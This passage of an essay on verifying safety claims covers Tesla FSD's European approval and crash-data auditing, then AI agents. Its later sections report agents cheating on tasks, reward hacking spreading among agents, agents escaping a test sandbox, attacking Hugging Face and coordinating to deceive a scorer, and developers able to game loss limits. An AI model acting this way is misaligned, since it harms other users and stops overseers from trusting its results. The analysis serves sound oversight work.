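| UL 4600 | The company | An independent assessor, possibly in-house | What the company chooses to release | The company revises its safety case |
| ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 | The company | The company, or an assessor it hires | What the company chooses to release | The company repeats the affected analysis |
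| UN regulation | The company, plus official tests | An approval authority, where countries use them | No general duty to publish | The authority decides whether the approval still holds |
| Britain's Act | The company, plus government monitoring | The government and its inspectors | An annual report | The government can change or suspend the authorisation |

None of these rules requires a company to publish the number of crashes and miles driven for each software version. Without those numbers, an outsider has to trust whoever checked the company's claim.

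### What the Dutch authority examined

Europe's approval of Tesla's FSD (Supervised) shows how much trust such checks can require. Carmakers need official approval before they sell a car in Europe, unlike in the United States. EU rules allowed hands-free driver assistance only on highways, so Tesla applied for a new-technology exemption under Article 39. One national authority can approve the system provisionally, other countries can choose to recognise that approval, and a committee of member states votes on extending it to the whole EU.

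The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's system on April 10, 2026. Electrek (2026) reports that the approval falls under UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance. According to The Next Web (2026), Tesla supplied data from 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads, 4,500 closed-track tests and 13,000 ride-along evaluations, and met more than 400 requirements.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes RDW's own work, including more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, some of it in heavy city traffic and extreme weather. RDW checked how Tesla had collected its data, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW compared test cars using FSD in Europe with the newest Teslas without it, which avoids the mistake of comparing new Teslas with old cars of other makes.

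This is a serious review, but RDW hasn't published what it measured. The data covered about 1.1 million miles (1.8 million kilometres). Tesla's own European figures imply that its manually driven cars have roughly one major collision every 3.5 to 4 million miles, or about 0.3 over that distance, so RDW can't have shown that FSD reduces serious crashes. It presumably compared more frequent events, such as hard braking or drifting out of the lane, and the value of the comparison depends on which events it used.

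RDW's conclusion also changed, from "safer than other driver assistance systems" in April to "at least as safe" in June. To support "safer", the data must make it unlikely that the two are equal. No amount of driving can rule out a tiny difference, so to support "at least as safe", RDW would first have to decide how much worse FSD could be and still count as equal. It published no such margin. The data it described covered Teslas with and without FSD, but its conclusion was about other driver assistance systems in general. RDW attributed FSD's comparative safety to Tesla's strict monitoring of the driver.

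### Three collisions and no relevant incidents

RDW reported that by mid-June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system "without any relevant incidents". The Dutch transport minister gave the distance as 24 million miles, which is 61% further. Tesla reported 23.6 million kilometres up to June 5, with no collisions on highways and three on smaller roads, according to Stockopedia's *Dutch transportation minister defends Tesla FSD approval*.

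RDW and Tesla can both be right if none of the three collisions was "relevant", but neither has published a definition. The definition matters a great deal. In 15 million miles, manually driven Teslas in Europe would have about four major collisions. If all three collisions were major, the system's record looks similar to that of manual driving. If none were, a system no better than manual driving would have only about a 2% chance of going that distance without a major collision.

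RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly for now, so it should notice a problem sooner. The public doesn't get those reports.

### What other countries questioned

In Reuters' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* (2026), RDW's general manager said, "Trust us on this, we tested it extensively," but other regulators had questions. A Swedish investigator was surprised that Tesla let the system exceed the speed limit. A Finnish official asked whether Tesla really meant to allow hands-free driving on icy roads at 80 km/h, and Nordic regulators wondered how the system would handle moose. Some regulators were impressed, including a Danish one who rode in the cars through rush hour in Copenhagen.

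In *Questions on RDW’s Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (2026), the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, put nine questions to RDW. It asked for evidence of benefits beyond those of the emergency braking and lane-keeping systems that EU cars must already have. It also asked whether RDW had tested the system at night and in other countries, and how reliably the car detects a driver holding a phone. In a later letter, ETSC urged ministers not to recognise the Dutch approval until someone other than the manufacturer had answered such questions in public.

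Outsiders are unlikely to get full answers from regulators. Reuters' *Pressured by Tesla, European regulators keep 'Full Self-Driving' safety data secret* reports that in April 2025 a Tesla employee asked RDW, the Dutch vehicle regulator, to confirm that it would "never" release one document, and said Tesla couldn't provide more information until the matter was settled. RDW says it makes its own decisions about trade secrets. Regulators in six other countries also refused to release data on Full Self-Driving's tests or performance.

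One regulator, the Norwegian roads authority, said the Dutch data differ from Tesla's published statistics, and told drivers that the published statistics make the cars look safer. Regulators keep the Dutch data confidential, so the public sees Tesla's more favorable numbers instead.

Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* (2026) describes how Tesla also made its claims of seven times fewer crashes and 32,000 lives saved in a presentation to Swedish officials. RDW said it doesn't rely on marketing claims, and it had already warned that the American and European versions of the software aren't comparable. But a Greek regulator explained his country's plan to approve FSD by citing a large drop in accidents in data "from the other side of the Atlantic".

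The objections changed the product. Drivers in Europe had been able to set the car to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. Claims Journal's *Sweden May Oppose Tesla’s Supervised Self-Driving Tech in Europe Over Speeding Concerns* (2026) reports that the Swedish Transport Administration wanted the committee to reject the system unless Tesla removed this feature. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that RDW approved a lower maximum of 10% in November. On an 80 km/h road, this reduced the top setting from 120 to 88 km/h. Braking from 120 km/h takes 86% more distance than from 88 km/h. Tesla also tightened its monitoring of drivers and renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving.

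Anyone can see all three from the driver's seat. As far as the public record shows, no country won a change by challenging the crash data or test results, which suggests that outsiders are most effective when they can observe the problem themselves.

The committee has met twice without voting, and Reuters' *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech* (2026) reports that the next meeting is on December 15. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. Claims Journal's *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level* (2026) reports that France, one of the loudest critics, now plans to vote in favour, and that a rejection would cancel the national approvals already granted. RDW had earlier said that the exemption would remain valid in the Netherlands if there was no majority. *Tesla Assisted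 Driving* (Jakobi, 2026) reports that the European Commission expects further safety changes before approving the system.

The version before the committee isn't the one that drove the 24 million kilometres. RDW did at least assess the changes before drivers got them, a step that California doesn't generally require for a retrained model.

### Fixing the claim before counting

RDW's review is a good model for the validator, but the public also needs a way to check the result. ETSC's spokesperson suggested that Tesla give its data to a university, where a qualified researcher could verify it. The procedure below describes how that would work. It applies when a company wants to advertise a safety figure, so a company could still get permission to drive without following it.

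The company registers its claim, with all seven parts filled in, before the driving begins. Otherwise it could pick a flattering combination of outcome, road type and attribution window after seeing the results. If a fleet is exactly as safe as human drivers and the company tries ten unrelated combinations, each with a 5% chance of falsely showing that the fleet is safer, the chance of at least one false pass is about 40%.

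Every company then counts crashes the same way. Airbag deployments in any vehicle are a good main outcome because the cars record them, and police and repair shops can also see them. A 30-second attribution window matches NHTSA's, and publishing a second count at five seconds would show how much the window's length affects the count. The crash definition should also match the one used in the data on human drivers, for instance by leaving out properly parked cars and ignoring fault.

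### Auditing the miles and sealing the records

A wrong mileage figure distorts a crash rate as much as a wrong crash count does, as the Dutch mix-up over miles and kilometres shows. Companies should report miles by software version, type of road and whether anyone was supervising. An auditor can check the totals against odometer readings from a random sample of cars, taken at their regular inspections.

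This needn't reveal where anyone went, because each car can sort its own miles by road type and send only the totals. Totals for a small group could still identify someone, such as the only owner in a rural district whose car runs a particular release, so the auditor would merge groups until each contained, say, 50 cars.

Crash records need protection against later editing. A standard way to do this is to give each record a hash, a short string of characters calculated from its contents. Each hash also includes the one before it:

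hash of record 12 = H(record 12 + hash of record 11)

As the car drives, it sends only the hashes of its records to an outside body. Each hash depends on the one before it, so if someone later changes a record, its hash and all the later ones no longer match those on file. If someone deletes a record, the chain has a gap. The hashes reveal nothing about the software, so the company can keep the video and sensor data private until somebody needs to examine a crash.

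The record should run until well after the car has come to rest. In the Cruise case, a sealed record of the minutes after the first impact would have shown regulators that some of the video was missing. An investigator could also use a record that Tesla couldn't have altered to check the company's redacted explanations for the two fatal stops that Popa describes.

A sealed record can still be inaccurate. If the software never detected a pedestrian, the sealed list of detected objects won't include one, so the record also needs the raw camera images. A crash can destroy the car's modem before it sends the last hash, but the outside body would notice that the car had stopped sending hashes and could ask why.

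### Who keeps the data

An independent data holder, such as a university or public agency, receives the hashes, mileage totals and crash lists. It also gets crash lists from police and insurers and checks them for crashes the company missed.

Companies will mainly object that releasing the data would reveal trade secrets. Tesla asked a US court to block the release of crash data because competitors could use it to "assess the efficacy" of its system, according to The Drive. Tesla also asked NHTSA to keep marked information on 22 reported crashes confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2025). But a company that advertises how well its system works can't reasonably treat evidence of that performance as a secret.

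Some of the material deserves protection. Video, maps and the network's internal outputs could help a competitor build a similar system, so the data holder would keep them private and publish only crash counts, miles and rulings. Waymo also has a fair concern that rivals could use the mileage to work out how heavily it uses its fleet, and publishing the miles a few months late would reduce that problem. Oliver Carsten, a transport-safety professor at the University of Leeds who has helped write European automated-driving rules, told Reuters he saw no reason why details of RDW's tests and Tesla's performance couldn't be public.

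A different risk is that the checker becomes too friendly with the companies it checks. In the EU, a manufacturer chooses which national authority to apply to, and authorities charge fees. This gives them a reason to keep applicants happy, though it doesn't show that RDW, the Dutch authority, was lenient. A regulator should instead fund the data holder through a levy on all companies, and no company should be able to choose its own auditor. The regulator could also test auditors by planting errors in the files. An auditor who finds only 12 of 20 has probably missed real errors too.

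The data holder should publish the human benchmark, the formula and the rule for missing data before calculating any results, then run the calculation once. Anyone can repeat the calculation from the published table, and critics who prefer another benchmark can substitute their own.

People will still disagree about individual crashes, so a small panel should rule on them before anyone calculates the result. The panel should work from the sealed records, with the company's name removed, and not from the company's description, since Jang's results suggest that such descriptions can obscure which car hit the other. The panel would publish its reasons, and the data holder would publish the result both with and without the disputed crashes.

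### Two companies and one year of driving

Suppose two driverless taxi companies, Aldine and Brook, each report 50 million miles in a year. Human drivers in their cities have 1.6 airbag crashes per million miles on city streets and 0.4 on highways. (The companies and all their numbers are invented.)

Without the procedure, both companies use the city-street rate, under which human drivers would have had 80 crashes. Aldine counts 10 and advertises that it is eight times safer than a human. Brook counts 16, advertises that it is five times safer, and accuses Aldine of cheating.

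The mileage audit changes both claims. Aldine drove 30 million of its miles on highways, so human drivers would have had only 44 crashes on the same roads (20 × 1.6 + 30 × 0.4). Brook drove only on city streets, but a test driver was at the wheel for 5 million of its miles. That leaves 45 million driverless miles, on which human drivers would have had 72 crashes.

The data holder next checks the crash count. Aldine had left out a crash that happened 12 seconds after a remote operator took over, because it counted only crashes within five seconds of a takeover. Including that crash brings the count to 11. Police and insurers know of nine airbag crashes involving Aldine's cars. Eight are already among the 11, so the data holder adds the ninth, for a total of 12.

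The overlap also gives an estimate of how many crashes nobody reported. Aldine's list included eight of the nine crashes that other people knew about, or 89%. If it included the same share of all crashes, there were about 12.4 in total (11 ÷ 0.89), close to the 12 now known. The estimate would be too low if the same crashes tend to be missing from both lists, for example because they happened on empty roads at night.

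The panel then considers two disputes. Aldine says that one of its taxis was parked when a van hit it, but the sealed record shows the taxi waiting for help in a traffic lane, so the crash counts. Brook wants to exclude a crash in which the other driver ran a red light, but the panel keeps it because the human benchmark includes such crashes too. One of Brook's 16 crashes happened with a test driver aboard, so the panel excludes it, along with the miles driven with a test driver aboard.

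| | Aldine | Brook |
|---|---|---|
| Advertised | 8 times safer | 5 times safer |
| Driverless miles after the audit | 20 million city, 30 million highway | 45 million city |
| Crashes expected of human drivers | 44 | 72 |
| Crashes after matching and rulings | 13 | 15 |
| Result | 3.4 times safer | 4.8 times safer |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.0 to 6.4 | 2.9 to 8.6 |

The procedure shows that both fleets had fewer airbag crashes than human drivers would have had, by more than chance can explain. It also shows that Aldine's figure of "eight times" is wrong, mostly because of the highway miles. The panel's ruling against Aldine over one crash made little difference, since Aldine's result would have been 3.7 without that crash.

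Brook now looks safer, but chance alone would produce a gap this large more than a third of the time, so neither company should advertise that it is safer than the other. If the gap is real, the companies would need about nine years of driving at the same pace to have a good chance of confirming it.

Aldine introduced a new release late in the year. The breakdown by version shows that it had five crashes where human drivers would have had 10, while the older releases had eight where human drivers would have had 34. The new release could be worse than the old ones, or the difference could be chance. The data can't rule out that it is slightly worse than human drivers. Aldine can truthfully advertise last year's result, but it can't yet claim the same for the software its passengers are riding with today. To do that, it would have to put the new release through pre-release tests that give faster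 results, and keep counting crashes on the road.

Some disagreements are about which question to ask rather than about these data. A critic may want a comparison with sober drivers, or care more about blocked ambulances than airbag deployments. Those critics can register a different question for the following year, but someone still has to decide which question matters for a permit.

### Cost, delay and who could require it

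A fixed cost falls hardest on small companies. If the procedure cost $500,000 a year, it would add one cent per mile for a fleet driving 50 million miles a year and 25 cents for one driving 2 million. Charging by the mile would help. A small company could also delay the procedure, since a fleet that has driven less than about 2 million miles can't show that it has fewer airbag crashes than human drivers. Until then, it could publish its test results without claiming to be safer than people.

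A company might not volunteer for any of this. In June 2026, NHTSA withdrew AV STEP, a proposed voluntary programme for automated vehicles. Covington notes that industry comments suggested few companies would have joined, while safety advocates thought a voluntary programme was too weak. A voluntary version of the procedure would probably attract companies that expected good results, but it could still be useful because customers could ask the others why they hadn't joined.

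Congress is considering two bills that could give regulators more evidence. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would direct NHTSA to write safety regulations for automated vehicles and, as introduced in the House, would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case. The BUILD America 250 Act, which a House committee approved in May, would set federal requirements for driverless trucks and buses, including incident reports, and would let a federal agency override some state rules. But the public couldn't check a safety case that stayed in a regulator's files, as with the evidence behind the Dutch approval. Incident reports without mileage, like NHTSA's crash reports, couldn't be used on their own to calculate crash rates.

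The most serious objection to checking is that it takes time, and a system that prevents crashes can't do so until it is approved. One Norwegian Tesla owner told regulators that refusing FSD could lead to deaths. If FSD halves major collisions, as Tesla's fairest American comparison suggests, a rough estimate from the Dutch figures is that it prevented about one a month in the Netherlands during its first two months or so. The number would be several times higher across Europe. But if FSD makes driving more dangerous, delaying it prevents crashes.

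That is a reason to keep approval reviews short, and perhaps to approve a system for a limited number of cars while the evidence comes in, but not to let companies skip the procedure described here. The procedure delays only the advertisement, and Aldine's taxis carried passengers all year while the data holder did its count.

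## What carries over to other learned agents?

Companies also make safety claims about software agents, which are language models connected to tools. Given a request such as "free up space on this server", an agent runs commands and reads the results until it finishes or gives up. As with an end-to-end driving model, no programmer wrote rules for its choices, and most of the published figures about it come from its developer. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that plans to audit AI developers are premature, because the developers don't make standardised claims that anyone could verify or falsify.

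Everything that a claim about driving needs has some counterpart for software agents, but several of the counterparts are much harder to supply.

| Requirement | Driving | Software agents |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Airbag deployment | Differs for each task, and damage may go unnoticed |
| Exposure | Miles | Tasks or runs, which vary enormously |
| Human benchmark | Police and insurance records | Rarely exists, though an employer could measure one |
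| Attribution | System on within 5 or 30 seconds of impact | Who proposed each action and who approved it |
| Version | Software release | Model, instructions, tools and permissions |
| Outside access | Crash reports and vehicle records | Command logs, which companies keep private |

### What is a cheating rate a rate of?

The security firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It puts many companies' agents through the same tests, one of which measures how often they cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage cache. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash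 in 62.8%.

Each figure is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Every scenario counts for 4% of the result, however rarely it comes up in real work. Claude Fable 5.2 could have scored 4.1% by cheating occasionally in every scenario, or by cheating nearly every time in one and almost never in the rest. In the second case, a customer whose work resembles that one scenario would see much more cheating than the average suggests. Gray Swan publishes results for each of its 11 test environments, so customers can check the ones closest to their own work.

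The damage an agent does on the job depends on two other things as well:

harmful cheats per task = chance that a task offers a way to cheat × chance that the agent takes it × chance that this does harm

Gray Swan's figure estimates the middle term, assuming that all its scenarios offer a way to cheat. In a hypothetical example, an agent that takes 4% of its opportunities to cheat would cheat on 0.4% of its tasks if one task in ten offered an opportunity. An agent that takes only 0.8% would cheat twice as often if every task offered one. The last term can change too. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, the institute warned that harm could grow even if the cheating rate stayed constant, because more capable models could find more damaging ways to cheat.

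Small gaps in the ranking mean little because the scores are uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But luck can't explain the gap between scores of 0.8% and 62.8%. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, though this also prevents the public from judging whether the scenarios are fair. It pays for the public tests itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but it sells private evaluations to AI developers.

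### Counting cheats

Analysts can get very different pass rates from the same runs, depending on whether they count passes achieved by cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited every run from 22 models attempting 23 hacking exercises. Under ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of attempts, but excluding passes achieved by cheating lowers the rate to 26.1%. Cheating therefore accounted for 37.1% of the passes.

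Earlier audits of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, had found cheating in 0.3% of logs and in 3.4% of successful runs. The new result is about 50 times worse when attempts are compared with logs, which is fairer than comparing 37.1% with 0.3% and getting a factor of more than 120. Different models, different instructions or better detection could explain the remaining difference. NIST, the US standards institute behind the 0.3% figure, cautions that its figures cover only the cheating its tool detected and aren't an absolute claim about how any model behaves.

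Detection is a bigger problem for these agents than for driving systems because someone has to decide what counts as cheating. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counts an action as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or breaks an explicit rule. It uses another language model to search the logs, and treats the results as lower bounds because that model may miss some cases. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) avoids relying on a judge by planting shortcuts in the tasks, so that a program can detect when an agent uses one. This is the closest thing agents have to an airbag sensor, although it only detects the planted shortcuts.

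The version record also has to include the instructions given to the model. When Kouremetis added a list of prohibited behaviours and a warning that cheating meant failure, the overall tendency to cheat dropped from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more. A customer who rewrites the instructions is therefore no longer using the system that the developer tested.

### Teammates and supervisors

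An agent's surroundings can affect its behaviour more than its instructions do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that could see a record of their teammates' work. When the record was empty, 33% of agents cheated, and 94% did after seeing a teammate's cheat that had passed. After an AI reviewer had rejected a cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

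A claim about an agent therefore has to specify who else is working on the task, much as a claim about a car has to specify the roads. Cheats, like crashes, can also come in clusters. A hundred cheats in one network may all come from a single bad example, so they can provide far less evidence about the model than a hundred independent ones.

People also share control with agents, as drivers do with FSD. Anthropic discusses this in a passage that Ftrain reposted. The evaluation group METR estimated that an older model, Claude Opus 4.5, could complete half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours. In actual use of Anthropic's coding agent, 99.9% of uninterrupted stretches of work lasted less than about 42 minutes. Anthropic points out that these numbers measure different things, since METR's five hours is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. METR also tests models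 without human interaction, whereas in real use Claude stops to ask questions and users interrupt it. A low accident rate in real use is therefore partly due to those users.

### Harm without a crash report

Harm from software agents can be harder to notice than a car crash. Everyone in a car notices an airbag deployment, but a team may take weeks to notice that a file is missing. The public record of agent harm includes only what people notice and write about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 incidents that users reported in public posts, 121 of them severe. It doesn't measure how much people used the agents, so it can't show whether agents are becoming more dangerous or just more widely used. NHTSA's crash counts also lack a measure of use, but companies must report those crashes.

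AI developers also have reporting duties, but the thresholds are much higher. The table compares NHTSA's order with the EU's AI Act and with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) as passed in 2025.

| | NHTSA's order | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildest reportable event | An automated car scrapes a kerb | Bodily injury, or deception by a model that materially increases catastrophic risk | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights |
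| Deadline | Five days, or monthly for minor crashes | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | "Without undue delay" |
| What the public sees | Each report, except redacted fields | An anonymised annual summary, from 2027 | No routine publication |
| Exposure | Not required | Not required | Not required |

An incident from July 2026 shows how much these thresholds could leave out. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were taking a cybersecurity test when some escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Faisal, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. If nobody was hurt, SB 53 would require a report only under its rule on deception, whereas Tesla had to report a robotaxi that touched a kerb at 2 mph. The deception rule excludes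 tests designed to provoke deception, which this one apparently wasn't, and covers only deception that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI would have to judge that risk for its own model, just as carmakers once judged which disengagements safety had required.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack, and OpenAI confirmed its involvement five days later. Outsiders have revealed other cases too. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes researchers who found 18,000 posts on a German wiki by agents that were supposed to have read-only internet access. The agents had used the wiki to share answers. OpenAI then said it was working on a framework for deciding when to share such incidents. Clark works for Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, but OpenAI acknowledged the incident. *AI agents attempted exploits on our website*, by the research group Epoch AI, reports that agents in another organisation's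 test probed the group's site and impersonated staff in October 2026, but did not reach private data.

SB 53 lets the public report incidents, which could help with cases like these. Ziosi (2026) writes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the act will affect AI rules elsewhere. Requiring monthly counts of minor incidents and the number of tasks performed would bring the act much closer to what the driving disputes have shown regulators need.

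### Two developers and one measure of capability

OpenAI and Anthropic are also arguing about how to measure what a model can do. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. The limits would rely partly on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before its developer trains it further to solve problems and follow instructions. For N words (or pieces of words),

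loss = −(1 ÷ N) × the sum of ln(probability the model gave each correct word)

The result is often expressed as perplexity, which is e^loss. A model that gives each correct word a one-in-ten chance has a loss of 2.3 and a perplexity of 10. Lower is better for both.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, called the proposal valuable and published Anthropic's own curve, but listed three drawbacks. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026) reports the details. First, loss doesn't reflect anything a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had nearly the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's combined measure of capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Second, developers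 could make their loss look worse with almost no effort and without weakening the model. Third, a limit might push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misaligned behaviour.

According to Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, OpenAI's Pachocki had already acknowledged that the measure leaves out advances beyond pretraining and is hard to compare across companies. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, explains that each company measures loss on its own text in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. An outside body could make the losses themselves comparable by testing every model on the same secret text.

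Gaming would be harder to prevent. Carmakers want figures that make their cars look better than they are, but a developer facing a limit would want its model to look worse. Larsen and colleagues note that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give every word containing a Z a probability of zero, so its loss would be infinite on any text that includes a word such as "zebra". An auditor who checks only for inflated results would miss this.

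Kaplan would add measures of the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. These would make gaming harder because a developer would have to depress several measures at once. But *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) warns that the capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

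### What an outside evaluator can publish

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team access like an employee's. No carmaker is known to have given an outside evaluator such access. Anthropic said it couldn't publish all of its safety evidence because some would help malicious users or competitors.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows what that access allows. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore depend on METR's judgement, as Europeans depend on RDW's. METR was at least allowed to disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and to list the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible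 interpretations, which makes the redactions a bigger problem, because other experts might have interpreted it differently.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing three measures, including how well the company oversees its agents' actions. Waymo publishes nothing comparable about its onboard checker.

### Safety cases for systems nobody fully specified

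A safety case for a car begins with a list of hazards. Lee and colleagues argue that this approach is insufficient for general AI systems, because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. In January 2026 they proposed that developers revise the case whenever tests or real use reveal something new, and link its claims to live measurements.

Lee and colleagues offer reusable patterns for four problems: finding unexpected abilities, judging a system when no one knows the right answers, handling updates, and deciding whether a risk is below an acceptable threshold. They apply their approach to a government system that uses AI to evaluate tenders. Such a system can't have a crash, and experts may disagree about which bid should have won, so the argument would have to be comparative, for example that the system is no worse than the officials who did the job before.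 They acknowledge a weakness in such arguments, which is that nobody formally certified the older process either.

Updates cause more trouble for agents built on language models than for cars. Tesla decides when to change its own software, but an organisation that builds on another company's language model may find that the model has changed without notice. Its safety case would then describe a system it no longer runs. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a perplexity limit, because the promise involves no concrete metric. A safety case would be harder to game if its lowest-level claims specified numbers in advance.

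### An agent and an employee

Take the claim "our agent is safer than an employee at clearing shared storage". A checkable version could look like this, with invented numbers:

*From January to March, release 3.1 of the agent, with its published instructions and permission to delete files, made 8 harmful deletions in 20,000 clean-up jobs. Employees made 20 in another 20,000. A deletion is harmful if it removes a file that another team needs and takes more than an hour to put right, and it counts if anyone reports it within 30 days. A random draw decided who got each job. An employee reviewed the agent's list of files before it deleted anything.*

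The agent's rate is 2.5 times lower, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.1 to 6.6. The random draw makes this a better comparison than Tesla's, because nobody could save the easy jobs for the agent. An auditor could check the deletions against the storage system's log if the agent had no permission to edit that log.

The last sentence of the claim matters most. Suppose the log shows that reviewers stopped another 30 harmful deletions. Without the reviewers, the agent would have made 38, nearly twice as many as the employees, so it would be safer than an employee only with a reviewer. A list of files shows exactly what the agent was about to delete, whereas FSD's crash record can't separate the software's performance from the driver's.

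The auditor should also ask how many separate mistakes caused the eight deletions. If they all came from misreading one folder name, the confidence interval is too narrow, and one fix might prevent all eight.

After each update, the company could run thousands of jobs on copies of the storage in a few days, which carmakers can't do with real roads. But a model may behave differently when it detects a test, so the company would still have to count deletions in real use.

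Even a solid result would apply only to storage clean-ups. Analysts can reweight crash rates to fit a city with a different mix of roads, but nobody has a formula for converting an agent's rate of harmful deletions into its rate of mistaken payments.
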